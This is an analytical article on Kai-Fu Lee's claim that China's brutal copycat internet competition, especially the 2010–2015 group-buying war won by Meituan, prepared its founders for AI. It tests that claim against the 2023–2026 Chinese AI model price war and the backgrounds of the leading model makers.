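# Kai-Fu Lee's "gladiator coliseum" of Chinese copycat startups as a precedent for AI competition

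## Lee's argument: how copying and price wars were said to prepare China for AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwan-born computer scientist and investor, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying artificial intelligence. As part of this case, the book's second chapter, "Copycats in the Coliseum", claims that Chinese internet companies fought one another so brutally, with copied products, price wars and dirty tricks, that the founders who survived were unusually well suited to building AI businesses. If this claim (the coliseum account) is right, fierce competition gives an AI industry an advantage that research talent and money do not.

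Lee started out as a researcher. He recalls that, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote a program that in 1986 became the first to beat a member of the world championship team at the board game Othello. After taking his doctorate in 1988 he held executive posts at Apple, SGI, Microsoft and Google, according to the biography in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, and he ran Google's Chinese business until September 2009. That year he founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm in Beijing. In his January 2019 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said that the firm invested almost only in China and that AI was its largest field. He later started an AI model company, 01.AI. Lee therefore has a stake in the thesis, because anyone who accepts that Chinese founders have an edge in AI has a reason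 to back the companies he owns. His position also gave him a close view of the founders he describes.

A copycat is a company that begins by imitating an existing product, usually an American one. Lee defends the practice, comparing it to the way Chinese clockmakers once learned their craft by reproducing European clocks, or the way piano students start with other people's music. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Kai-Fu Lee*, he said that around 2009 a Chinese founder could hardly raise money without naming the American product he or she was copying. Investors phrased the question politely, asking who had proven the business model. Thousands of copycats entered group buying, the online sale of discount vouchers for local businesses, which the American company Groupon had made popular. Lee's main example is that contest, and his model gladiator is Wang Xing, who founded its eventual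 winner, Meituan.

The AI Lee has in mind is deep learning, which uses a network of many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers give the network many past cases and a goal instead of writing rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs serve the goal. In lending, an example Lee often uses, the engineer supplies the records of past borrowers and sets a low default rate as the goal, and the system learns which facts about a borrower matter. Some are odd, such as the battery level of an applicant's phone, which correlates slightly with repayment. Two limits of the method shape the rest of Lee's argument. Each system handles only one narrow task, and it needs enormous amounts of data to do so.

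### The argument in steps

The first four steps below concern the Chinese internet up to 2018; the last two carry the result over to AI.

1. Rivals crowd into every promising business. In *AI Superpowers* Lee gives cultural reasons for this: people accept copying, founders have a scarcity mentality, and they will dive into any industry that looks promising.

2. A good idea protects nobody, because competitors stand ready to reverse-engineer any digital product. Founders who have built something people want, Lee writes in *AI Superpowers*, "don't get to declare victory. They have to declare war."

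3. Survival therefore depends on speed, cost control, fundraising and barriers to imitation. Lee described the routine to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's interview series, in 2018: work from nine to nine, six or seven days a week, with one person making all the decisions. Money buys customers. Tencent, the owner of the app WeChat, spent billions on its payment service when the rival Alipay seemed to have won, and went from nothing to half the market in about four years. The barrier Lee cares about most is what he calls "going heavy", which means taking on costly physical work that a rival cannot reproduce by copying software. Meituan's fleet of 600,000 delivery riders is his stock example.

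4. The people still standing are gladiator entrepreneurs, founders whom copying, price wars and dirty tricks have hardened. Lee calls them the most valuable product of the copycat era. At the Council on Foreign Relations he set them against the salespeople whom American companies sent to run their Chinese offices. The gladiators might own sixty percent of their companies, and "they want everyone else to lose".

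5. AI has passed from an age of discovery into an age of implementation, in which applying known methods matters more than finding new ones.

6. An age of implementation rewards the gladiator entrepreneur over the elite researcher, and China has more gladiators.

Almost everything about AI in this chain of reasoning depends on the fifth step. In *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* (2018), Lee told IEEE Spectrum that many practitioners now know the algorithms, so the advantage goes to whoever moves fastest, executes best and has the most money and data. He likes to compare AI to electricity, whose invention led to a long period of finding uses for it. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that much AI software was open-source and that a new graduate could be building products with it within a year.

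The change also affects which kind of talent matters. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee estimated that Americans outnumber Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts". He said China has more people than the United States among a hundred thousand regular experts, and a lot more among a million "mini-experts". He gave no source for these round numbers. He concluded that China had all the engineers it needed to make AI products, but not the people who would transform the field.

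Lee's interviews give several reasons why surviving a voucher price war might prepare a founder for AI. The most concrete is experience with tedious work, which AI requires because real data is full of errors. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lee said an American engineer looks for a cleverer algorithm that tolerates bad data, while a Chinese engineer tries every known configuration on many machines and works with thousands of people to label and correct the data. If the second approach wins, a founder who has managed a large workforce of couriers already has relevant practice.

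Another answer is that AI markets should tend towards monopoly and so favor founders who fight for the whole market from the start. A large customer base produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product keeps the customers. Lee also thinks Chinese companies are more willing to "tweak the knob", meaning to set an AI system's goal to whatever makes the most money.

### Where the founders stand among China's other advantages

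Lee thought success in AI depended on more than founders. In *AI Superpowers* he lists four building blocks of an AI superpower: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. He changed their order from one interview to the next. In June 2018 he told the McKinsey Global Institute that data came first, entrepreneurs second and government support third. A few months later, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he began with hungry entrepreneurs and mentioned data after engineers. By January 2019 he was calling data "the most important". Clay Chandler's review of the book for Fortune, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018), also treated data as the center of the argument, with competition and state support adding to China's advantage.

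This makes the coliseum account hard to test from outcomes. If Chinese AI companies do well, the cause might be their data, their engineers or their government, and the founders' history might have contributed little. The factors are also hard to separate. Going heavy produces data, since a company that runs its own deliveries learns things about the physical world that a company selling vouchers does not. Lee told Peter Elstrom of Bloomberg Businessweek in *The race for AI supremacy* that the state mostly let companies try unproven technology and push into gray areas, as it did with mobile payments. That policy suits aggressive founders, so it would be difficult to say afterwards whether the policy or the founders deserved the credit.

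Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that China has three to four times more users, and that each user's data has three to four times more "depth" because people there pay, shop, order meals, hire bicycles and even settle taxes by phone. Multiplying the two gives nine to sixteen times more data. Lee's rough estimate was that a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American one would collect about ten times more data and "therefore build better AI".

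The first factor looks a little high. Chandler counted more than 800 million Chinese internet users, about two and a half times the whole US population then, or somewhat more counting only Americans who were online. Lee supported the second factor with examples but no measurements. The estimate also compares home markets, while the largest American companies collect data from most of the world. Lee conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than Tencent, but he replied that data from Estonia may not help a product in India, so detailed records from one population with a common language and habits could be more useful than sparse records from many. This is plausible for ad targeting or loans, but less obviously true for a task like recognizing objects in photographs, where variety helps.

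### The condition: no second breakthrough

When asked about the age of implementation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee began by saying that the idea assumes no "deep learning 2.0" is coming, and that this assumption "may very well be wrong". If a new technique made machine learning dramatically better, the United States would probably lead.

Lee discounted the possibility of another breakthrough because he counted only one real breakthrough in sixty-two years of AI research, deep learning, about ten years earlier. He thought another was possible within the next decade but did not know how likely it was. One event in six decades is weak evidence for a forecast in either direction, particularly when that event had just multiplied the money and the number of people in the field. Lee seems to have been aware of this, because when Knowledge at Wharton asked him which companies were most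 advanced, he volunteered that if anything overturned the book's thesis, it would probably come from Google.

Lee also identified some limits of known methods. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected large amounts of data to solve autonomous highway trucking, where China would probably lead. Full self-driving would likely need technologies nobody yet had, which would favor the United States. He put open-ended conversation in the same category, because he found it hard to imagine machine learning alone producing a system that could talk fluently about any subject. ChatGPT could do roughly that when it was released to the public less than five years after his book.

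### Two claims that need different evidence

In the coliseum account, Lee claims that competition made these founders formidable and that the skills they gained decide who succeeds in AI. Either claim could be true without the other. Lee's condition about a second breakthrough, for instance, affects only the claim about AI. Chinese founders could be as formidable as he says and still lose a contest decided by research.

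Lee's historical claim is also ambiguous because it combines two effects of competition, selection and learning. He told Elstrom to picture a pyramid in which a mass of copycats enters at the base, most fail because they never learn to build a good product, and a few learn from copying and make their next product or company better. Selection makes the survivors look strong by removing weak firms, without improving anyone, while learning makes the same founders better than they were before. Lee clearly believes in the learning effect. He told Elstrom that copying was "the best training ever", and in a talk at NYU Shanghai he described founders who "learn to grow very rapidly" because the environment is brutal. The difference may not matter much for a forecast about China, since the country ends up with capable founders either way. It matters a great deal to anyone using the story as a precedent,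 because under pure selection the price wars were an expensive way to find founders who were already good.

To show that founders learned from the competition, a study would have to follow the same founders across successive companies and compare them with founders of similar ability and experience who worked in calmer markets. If the eventual winners already had better training or more funding before the competition began, that would suggest it selected them rather than improved them. Victories over American companies inside China are weaker evidence than they seem. Lee said the American offices were run by managers who had sales quotas and hoped to be promoted back to headquarters within two years. An owner with most of his wealth in the company might well beat such a manager without ever having fought a price war. The economist Preston McAfee notes in his *Review of AI Superpowers* that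 Lee argues mainly from anecdote. He proposes looking at neutral markets such as Indonesia or Egypt, where Chinese internet firms should be flourishing if the competition really produced superior companies.

Testing Lee's claim that the internet wars prepared China for AI would require knowing who founded the leading AI companies and what put them ahead. It would help his case if veterans of those wars had won through speed, price and distribution, but not if the leaders had come from research laboratories or won through better methods or chips. In a January 2019 talk, Lee cited as evidence that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision, face recognition and drones were all Chinese. But those valuations could also reflect the size of the market or customers' willingness to buy, rather than the founders' skill. In the same talk, Lee said the companies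 in his portfolio sold a lot more software after the Chinese government published its national AI plan in 2017, because banks that had read the plan were more willing to buy.

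## The group-buying war of 2010 to 2015

The "war of a thousand groups" among Chinese group-buying sites began in 2010. Wang Xing won it, and nearly all of the sites failed.

Wang dropped out of an engineering doctorate at the University of Delaware to build a Chinese version of the social network Friendster, according to the opening of Lee's chapter, which Bookmate reproduces. The site, which Wang himself called "ugly", never took off. He later copied Facebook and Twitter, and in March 2010 he launched Meituan. Three of its main rivals, Lashou, 55tuan and 24quan, opened the same month, according to Tracey Xiang's 2014 profile of Meituan for TechNode.

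The group-buying sites all sold vouchers for restaurants, cinemas and hair salons at discounts of up to 90 percent, in offers that often lasted only a day, and took a commission from the merchant. The idea was partly Chinese, as three Wharton students noted in Knowledge at Wharton in 2011. Since about 2005, Chinese shoppers had been gathering in homes and conference rooms to haggle with vendors as a group, a practice known as *tuangou*.

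### How many sites there were

The students put the number of sites at more than 1,800 at the end of 2010 and 4,800 by the middle of 2011, an average of sixteen or seventeen new sites a day. Beijing Review, using data from the aggregator Goutuan.net, counted 5,595 on August 28, 2011. Alibaba Cloud's *The number of group buying sites plummeted*, a repost of data from another tracker, Tuan800, gives a peak of 5,058 that August and 176 sites left in mid-2014.

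Other counts do not fit this curve. *Group-buying sites hit by consolidation* (He, 2012) cited a Hangzhou research institute that counted only 3,909 sites in December 2011, while TechNode (2011) reported more than 6,000 that year, of which over 1,800 had already closed. One reason is that some totals include every site ever launched. CIO's *More group buying sites China close market goes up value* lists 6,177 sites launched in all and 2,695 operating at the end of 2012. Some closed sites also reopened. Marbridge Daily (2012) reported that 111 resumed business in the first quarter of 2012 and 51 in the second. Because a site costs almost nothing to keep online, counts also depend on whether a site with no new deals is still treated as a competitor.

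The distribution of sales matters much more to Lee's argument than the exact peak in the number of sites. The top twenty sites already had nearly 90 percent of sales in mid-2011, by the Wharton students' figures, and He reported more than 96 percent the next spring. Most of the five thousand sites therefore barely competed.

### Thin margins and other people's money

Beijing Review found that starting a site took about 2,000 yuan (a little over $300), software resembling Groupon's, and a few technicians and marketing staff. Keeping customers was much harder. The analyst Edward Yu said in the Los Angeles Times' *Groupon enters a crowded market for deals in China* that shoppers did not care who ran a site as long as it worked well and the price was good. The sites were so alike that merchants were no more loyal. Rivals could compete only on price and publicity, and both reduced what they earned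 from commissions. Groupon typically kept 30 to 50 percent of what a customer paid, while Chinese sites kept less than 10 percent. Average margins in China fell from 15–18 percent in late 2010 to 5 percent in 2011.

Investors covered the gap. Lashou raised $146 million in three rounds between July 2010 and March 2011, according to Xiang, and spent about $50 million on advertising in the first half of 2011. At a 5 percent margin, a site would need about $1 billion in voucher sales to earn that back, and Beijing Review put the entire industry's sales in those six months at $947 million. Lashou lost $60.5 million in the same period on revenue of $8.9 million, according to AVCJ's *VC backed Lashou targets USD100m in US listing*. TechNode's *Bigger Net Loss Means Better Chance of IPO Success* (2011) calculated that Lashou spent $6.19 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.44 at Groupon,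 which was also losing money.

Meituan sold much the same product but spent less on marketing. Xiang, drawing on a book about Wang by the reporter Li Zhigang, writes that the company bought online advertising instead of billboards and spent no venture money on marketing until at least July 2012. At a press conference in July 2011, Meituan showed reporters that the $62 million from its two funding rounds was still in the bank. It concentrated on local services, where margins were lower but it did not have to compete with the online retailer Taobao in physical goods, and it refunded buyers for vouchers that expired unused. In *AI Superpowers*, Lee explains Wang's strategy with the old advice to build high walls and store up grain, in this case venture funding, before claiming the throne.

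This account may have been polished a little in hindsight, because Meituan was thriftier than its rivals but still joined the advertising war. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meituan, like Lashou, ran a massive advertising campaign just before Groupon arrived, and the Wharton students saw its posters alongside those of Lashou and 55tuan in a Shanghai subway station.

The market shares below come from different trackers. Daxue Consulting's *Group buying in China* supplies the figures for 2013.

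| Period | Lashou | Meituan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 19% | 17% | Beijing Review |
| End of 2011 | 9.7% | 12.5% | TechNode |
| 2013 | 8.7% | 42.1% | Daxue Consulting |
| First half of 2014 | under 10%, together with 55tuan | 56% | TechNode |

The 2011 rows deserve little weight by themselves, because Lashou fell from first place in May, with 14.4 percent of the market, to tenth in June, with 5.1 percent. The later rows show a real change. Lashou applied to list its shares in the United States in the autumn of 2011, suspended the plan and lost its founder. *Where have China's big group-buying websites gone?* (Song, 2014) reported that a property and retail group from Nanjing bought what remained of the company in October 2014.

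The war ended in October 2015, when Meituan and Dianping, the last two large independents, agreed to merge because the money was running out, though neither had beaten the other. Dianping, a restaurant review site that had moved into vouchers, was by then Meituan's main rival. Alibaba backed Meituan and Tencent backed Dianping. Cendrowski (2015), in *This $15 billion deal shows how tough times are for Chinese VC*, reported that venture financing for Chinese internet companies had halved in the second quarter of that year and that Meituan had tried and failed to raise money at a valuation of $15 billion. Cendrowski also wrote that neither company had ever shown it could turn a profit. Meituan had claimed to break even at the end of 2012, and one of its vice presidents spoke of a margin of about 5 percent in October 2014, but it was a private company and outsiders had little means of checking.

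Lee told Beijing Review in 2011 that his firm had dropped its plans to invest in Chinese group-buying sites because the industry's prospects were so gloomy. He also expected only about ten firms to survive. His later admiration for the survivors is consistent with that decision, but he had chosen not to invest in the competition that he describes in the book as training.

### The fight over the name Kaixin

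One of the best-documented dirty tricks of the period ended in court. *Gloves come off when Chinese Web firms chase customers* (2010), a San Jose Mercury News report, describes how Binghao Cheng started a social network in 2008 and named it Kaixin, or "happiness". Cheng could not afford the matching web address, so he used Kaixin001. When the site became popular, a rival, Oak Pacific Interactive, bought the address without the digits and opened a similar network there. Oak Pacific, which had bought Wang Xing's Facebook copy in 2006, paid a reported $10,000 for the address, according to a Wall Street Journal blog post that China Digital Times quotes.

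Kaixin001 sued in May 2009. According to ChinaCSR, a Beijing court found no trademark infringement but held that using the same Chinese name was unfair competition. It ordered Oak Pacific to stop using the name and to pay 400,000 yuan, about $60,000. Oak Pacific said it would appeal. IP Dragon's *Why Kaixin001 Might Not Be Too Happy About Its Victory* (2010) noted that Oak Pacific could keep the web address, so anyone who typed it in still landed on Renren, Oak Pacific's main network. China IP News' *Supreme Court Issues Top Ten IPR Cases for 2011* (2013) reported that China's Supreme Court included the dispute among its top ten intellectual property cases of 2011.

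In the same Mercury News report, Google's first employee in China was already calling the competition "gladiatorial", so Lee did not invent the atmosphere or the metaphor in hindsight. The penalty came about a year and a half after the lawsuit and was small for a company that would list its shares in the United States in 2011, which helps explain why such tricks were common.

The episode doesn't convincingly show, though, that this kind of competition trains founders. Diverting a rival's users took $10,000 and a willingness to be sued, and it is hard to see what skill that would teach anyone for building AI. The tactic didn't make Renren a winner at group buying, either. Renren's voucher business lost $3.7 million in the first quarter of 2011, and Baidu later bought Nuomi, Renren's group-buying site.

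### Luck, selection and learning

Wang's survival does not prove that the war made him a better founder, or even that he was skilled to begin with, because chance alone could also leave one survivor. Suppose that 5,000 equally able firms enter a market, that none ever improves, and that each has an even chance of failing in every round. About 2,500 would remain after one round, 156 after five, and one after twelve, because 5,000 divided by 2¹² is 1.2. The real market went through almost five such halvings in three years, if Tuan800's fall from 5,058 sites to 176 is right.

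Suppose that one firm in ten starts out better and has a 70 percent chance of surviving each round, while the others still have a 50 percent chance. After twelve rounds, about seven of the better firms and one ordinary firm remain. The better firms have gone from 10 percent of the field to about 86 percent, though no firm has learned anything. An investor who met only the survivors could easily mistake this selection effect for training.

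Luck alone does not explain Meituan's success well. Wang was already conserving cash while Lashou was spending far more and still ranked near the top, so he chose his strategy before the outcome was clear. In 2011 he also predicted that 90 percent of the sites would shut by the end of that year. He was right to expect widespread closures, but they took longer than he predicted.

It is harder to say whether competition taught him this. Xiang traces Wang's refusal to spend venture money on marketing to his earlier loss of Xiaonei, a Facebook copy he had to sell because he could not raise the funds to keep going. Several of his old employees then went with him to Meituan. Wang failed, learned a lesson and made a better decision, which is what a learning effect would look like. But he learned this lesson by running out of money, which can happen to a founder in a calm market too. He learned more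 about politics than competition from Fanfou, his Twitter copy. The authorities objected to messages on it, the site went offline in 2009, and Sina Weibo had overtaken it by the time it returned.

Stories about founders who learn from their earlier companies are also subject to selection bias. Founders tend to keep starting companies until one succeeds and then stay with it, so a famous serial founder's latest company will nearly always be his best, whether or not he learned anything from the earlier ones.

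Bo Wu, the founder of Lashou, returned from Silicon Valley in 2000 and, according to the Mercury News, took five years to learn how to do business in China. When he heard one midnight that a competitor was promising users a secret prize, he called a 3 a.m. meeting and responded with a draw for a free iPhone. Few people in the reports of the time fit the description of a gladiator entrepreneur better, yet he lost to a founder who kept his money in the bank. Toughness and local experience may have been necessary in this market, but they did not distinguish the winner from the losers.

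Lee's leading example is a winner, whose career is consistent with the price war having taught founders something or having only selected the able ones. Any comparison with founders from calmer markets should therefore include the losers, who went through the same price war. Their next companies should also have done unusually well if the war taught them something, but their later records should look ordinary if it only selected. A researcher could start with the names on the trackers' lists for 2011. Comparing founders who held out until 2013 with those who quit within months would help less, since holding out is partly a sign of ability.

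### The protection objection

Some critics would say that the Chinese state made these winners by keeping the best foreign companies out. Blank (2013), in *China Startups The Gold Rush*, wrote that China had essentially closed its search, media and social network markets to foreign firms for ten years. IP Dragon raised the same point about the Kaixin dispute, since both networks had grown up behind a firewall that blocked Facebook. The objection also applies to Wang's apprenticeship copying Facebook and Twitter, because social networks were one of the markets Blank listed.

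Group buying was different in that China let Groupon in, and with powerful partners. By mid-2011 Groupon held 49 percent of the Chinese venture, Gaopeng, and Tencent held 40 percent, according to Marbridge Daily's *Gaopeng Records USD 47 Mln Net Loss for Q1-Q3 2011* (2011). An investment fund started by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, held another 10 percent.

Gaopeng, Groupon's Chinese venture, went badly from its first week. *Can Groupon crack the China puzzle?* (Mangalindan, 2011) repeated Chinese reports that Groupon's staff put the site online too early and that Tencent shut down the servers a day later. Many senior managers were foreigners or had grown up abroad. Groupon reportedly offered recruits as much as $30,000, more than four times what its rivals paid, and the heads of several Chinese sites responded by agreeing never to hire anyone who had worked at Gaopeng. The site launched in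 March in 11 cities, while Lashou was in more than 500. In May, more than 110,000 people entered its prize draw for an iPhone, which a Gaopeng employee won. The venture lost $46 million on revenue of $2 million in the first nine months of 2011, and it ended the year in fourteenth place with 2.9 percent of the market. AVCJ reported that Groupon merged it with FTuan, a site owned by Tencent, in June 2012.

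Groupon's defeat supports Lee's argument. The company had cash, the original product and a partner that ran China's most popular messaging service, but it still lost to local founders. According to the study guide to *AI Superpowers*, Lee's chapter includes the similar case of eBay, which refused to adapt its site to Chinese users and lost to Alibaba.

Groupon's defeat is weaker support for Lee's argument than it first appears. Groupon arrived a year after Meituan, when some 1,700 sites were already competing. By Tuan800's count, more than 96 of every 100 sites disappeared, and almost all of them were Chinese. FTuan, which had Tencent's backing and no American managers, ranked ninth in May 2012, one place above Gaopeng. Groupon's defeat shows that Chinese companies could win this market without protection, but not that Chinese founders in general were better than American ones, because nearly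 all the Chinese founders lost as well.

Google and Facebook are weaker evidence about founders because politics and competition are hard to separate in their cases. China blocked Facebook. Google never gained a large share of the Chinese market, and its usage fell further in 2010 after it stopped censoring search results and clashed with officials. The people in the industry the Mercury News interviewed thought government interference only partly explained why American companies failed. They are probably right, but many of them were competitors with an interest in saying so.

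Meituan won the voucher war and listed in Hong Kong in 2018, but it still had to fight further price wars. In 2025 it fought JD and Alibaba over deliveries within about half an hour, took a record 120 million orders on one day in July, and lost 23.4 billion yuan over the year on revenue of 364.9 billion, according to Daxue Consulting. That December it also gave up on community group buying, in which neighbors order groceries together and collect them from a local shop. Pinduoduo, founded in 2015 as the voucher war was ending, won that market.

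## The competition among Chinese AI model makers, 2023 to 2026

Veterans of China's internet wars, university researchers and a hedge fund manager have competed in the same market for AI models since 2023. This is the closest thing to a test of Lee's claim that price wars gave founders the skills needed to succeed in AI. Among the startups, those run by researchers have so far pulled ahead of those run by the veterans.

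### The hundred model war

The rush began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a deep learning system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Chinese laboratories released more than 100 such models in the first half of 2023. CCID Consulting, cited by the trade association BIIA, gave a lower count of 64 new models between January and July and about 130 since 2019. As with the group-buying sites, the total depends on what counts as an entrant. The Japan Times (2023) noted that companies had also announced dozens of industry-specific models, which link to a core model.

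*Hundred Model War*, by Colville, cites an early use of its title phrase in a March 2023 podcast, on which a Chinese entrepreneur predicted that only a few strong models would be left. As with the startups Lee described, many entrants were copycats. Colville writes that they often relied on OpenAI's technology, and that several large companies imitated the layout of ChatGPT's web page. By mid-2024 China had more than 300 large language models, but government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained that July of "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power".

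Entry was harder than it had been in group buying. A model maker needs expensive chips, and the government must approve a model before the public can use it. Regulators approved the first eight models in August 2023, and the total later grew to 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. The field was therefore smaller and better funded from the start.

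### Price cuts since 2024

DeepSeek, a small laboratory owned by a hedge fund, set off the price war. Model makers charge other companies by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

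The internet companies answered within days. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan on May 15. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free, as KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reported. The 99 percent cut usually attributed to ByteDance is relative to the prices of other Chinese models, not to ByteDance's own earlier price, according to Verdict.

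Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at its price. He believed the large companies had much higher costs and were losing money, following what he called "the familiar subsidy-burning logic of the internet era". Liang was talking about competitors, but The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) also traced the discounts to habits from e-commerce, food delivery and ride-hailing.

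The methods of earlier startups such as Lashou also spread to consumer AI products. Baidu announced in February 2025 that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free, according to Fortune (2025). At the Lunar New Year in 2026, ByteDance offered Doubao's users 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots and electric cars, while Alibaba gave each user of its Qwen chatbot a 25 yuan shopping voucher, The Information reported.

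Prices then rose in early 2026, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). When DeepSeek launched its V4 models in April, it warned that the larger one, V4-Pro, would cost up to twelve times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because the company was short of advanced chips, Digital Pakistan reported. On May 23 DeepSeek made a promotional 75 percent cut to V4-Pro permanent, lowering the top rate from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026).

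Others followed in the next few weeks. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 percent, Tencent cut the price of another by almost 70 percent, and the startup MiniMax halved the price of a new release.

DeepSeek's permanent price cut lasted less than three months. DeepSeek (2026) announced new rates from August 16, with a 50 percent discount outside peak hours. Moon (2026), in *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*, reported steep increases. The company lowered its prices again on September 10, when it released V4.1 Flash and began retiring V4-Pro. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, reported that a million tokens of output from V4.1 Flash cost 4 yuan off-peak and 8 yuan at peak hours. V4-Pro, a weaker model, cost 6 yuan in May.

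### Whether the low prices are subsidies

The cost of providing AI services has fallen, whereas group-buying sites competed by giving up commission without becoming cheaper to run. A language model stores intermediate results while processing a long text to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek (2026) attributed September's lower price to a new design that needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk space to store these results.

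The result can be a price war with healthy margins. Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that Liang told investors he wanted sales to other companies to pay back the cost of the equipment in ten months. Equipment that lasts five years would then earn six times what it cost, so about 83 percent of revenue would be gross profit, counting only the cost of equipment. Zhou cites a report that the actual gross margin was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026. An unnamed insider told Global Times that DeepSeek was charging little more than the cost of electricity, but that claim is hard to reconcile with such a margin.

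Gross margin leaves out research and salaries. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses leaked minutes of the meeting, Liang told the same investors only that DeepSeek could make a net profit soon if sales grew enough. This suggests that DeepSeek was not yet profitable overall, even though it made money selling tokens.

Some Chinese companies don't try to be the cheapest. Zhou describes Moonshot AI, for example, as competing on performance. Zhou estimated from a test of its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that renting the hardware to process a million input tokens and a million output tokens would cost about $17.70. Moonshot released K3's weights but restricted large cloud companies from selling access to the model, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). This restriction is the kind of barrier to imitation that Lee says Chinese founders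 learn to build, although Moonshot was founded by a researcher.

American companies cut prices too. Liu Sha (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that in August 2026 OpenAI lowered the prices of two models by 80 and 20 percent, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. Xinhua relayed a different explanation from people in the industry, who thought OpenAI was using its scale to squeeze competitors that rent their computing power. OpenAI made one of the deepest cuts of the year without any experience in Chinese price wars, so deep discounts are poor evidence of a skill that only gladiator entrepreneurs have.

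### Involution and Beijing's response

Chinese commentators call this kind of rivalry involution (*neijuan*), competition that exhausts all sides and wipes out profits. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes three forms of involution in AI, beginning with the price wars.

The second is poaching. China's leading labs are all within a two-hour flight of one another, and companies including ByteDance and Tencent have recruited researchers from rivals, sometimes with offers worth millions. Lin objects that this moves talent around without developing any. That is a little too strong, since high pay also draws students into the field and people who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but a company that expects to lose its researchers does have less reason to train them.

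Provincial governments drive the third form. Lin writes that more than thirty of them fund their own preferred AI companies, and Anhui province cites competition with other regions as the reason for its AI investments. This public money can sustain companies that would otherwise fail, which weakens the selection effect.

Beijing encouraged the contest before trying to restrain it. State media promoted the phrase "hundred model war" from 2023 on, as Colville shows, and presented the number of models as a national strength. By July 2025 Xi Jinping was asking in public whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. That rule is aimed at shopping and delivery platforms and does not obviously apply to a laboratory that lowers its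 own prices. Xi's remarks and the law did not stop the price war in AI, which continued with cuts in May and June 2026.

### Who founded the model makers

| Company | Founder or leader | Background |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Quantitative hedge fund |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tang Jie and colleagues | Research at Tsinghua University |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Machine learning research, doctorate from Carnegie Mellon |
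| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Research at the computer vision company SenseTime |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Research at Microsoft in Asia |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Existing companies | Chinese internet |
| Meituan | Wang Xing | Group buying and delivery |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan | The search engine Sogou |
| Lightyear | Wang Huiwen | Co-founder of Meituan |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | Research, management and venture capital |

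When the rush began, fame in the internet business looked like an advantage. DataFunSummit's *China's AI Startup Landscape* put Wang Huiwen, Wang Xiaochuan and Lee in a "big-boss" group and listed Tang among the academics.

None of the three big bosses ended up with a leading general-purpose model. Wang Huiwen started Lightyear in early 2023 but withdrew within months for health reasons, and Meituan took it over. Liang told his interviewer that Wang had borne all the losses himself. Baichuan turned to medical AI in 2025. Liu Sha describes three Chinese models as approaching Anthropic's Claude on several tasks. Two came from Z.ai and Moonshot, which were started by researchers, and the third came from Alibaba.

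Three startups are a small sample, and Wang Huiwen's illness is not evidence about his ability as a founder. Lee also does not fit the description of a gladiator, because he spent his career in research, management and investing. Still, money, reputation and an early start were not enough for the people with the most experience of Chinese internet competition.

The internet companies also helped the researchers succeed by funding them. According to MERICS, Alibaba invested billions of dollars in at least five leading AI startups. Liu Xiaojie reported that Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026, more than any other outside investor. Winning the internet wars mattered because the profits paid for other people's research. But any very profitable business could have supplied the money, and a hedge fund had already done so for DeepSeek.

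### Lee's own company

01.AI, which Lee founded in March 2023, is an awkward case for him. It was valued at $1 billion and raised $300 million from Alibaba and others, according to The Wire China. In January 2025 Alibaba and 01.AI announced a joint laboratory to develop models for Alibaba's business customers. Around the same time Lee said his company would stop training the largest models. In 2025 it moved to selling business software built on other companies' models, especially DeepSeek's.

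The move fits Lee's idea of an age of implementation. If strong models are available to everyone, a small company may do better by applying them than by training another. The move fits less well with the idea that research matters little, because 01.AI now depends on a company that had concentrated on research and paid little attention to products. The podcaster Bernard Leong told The Wire China that the cloud companies also had an advantage in distribution that Lee lacked. Founders could learn the value of distribution from the internet wars, but the companies that had won those wars controlled it.

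### DeepSeek and original research

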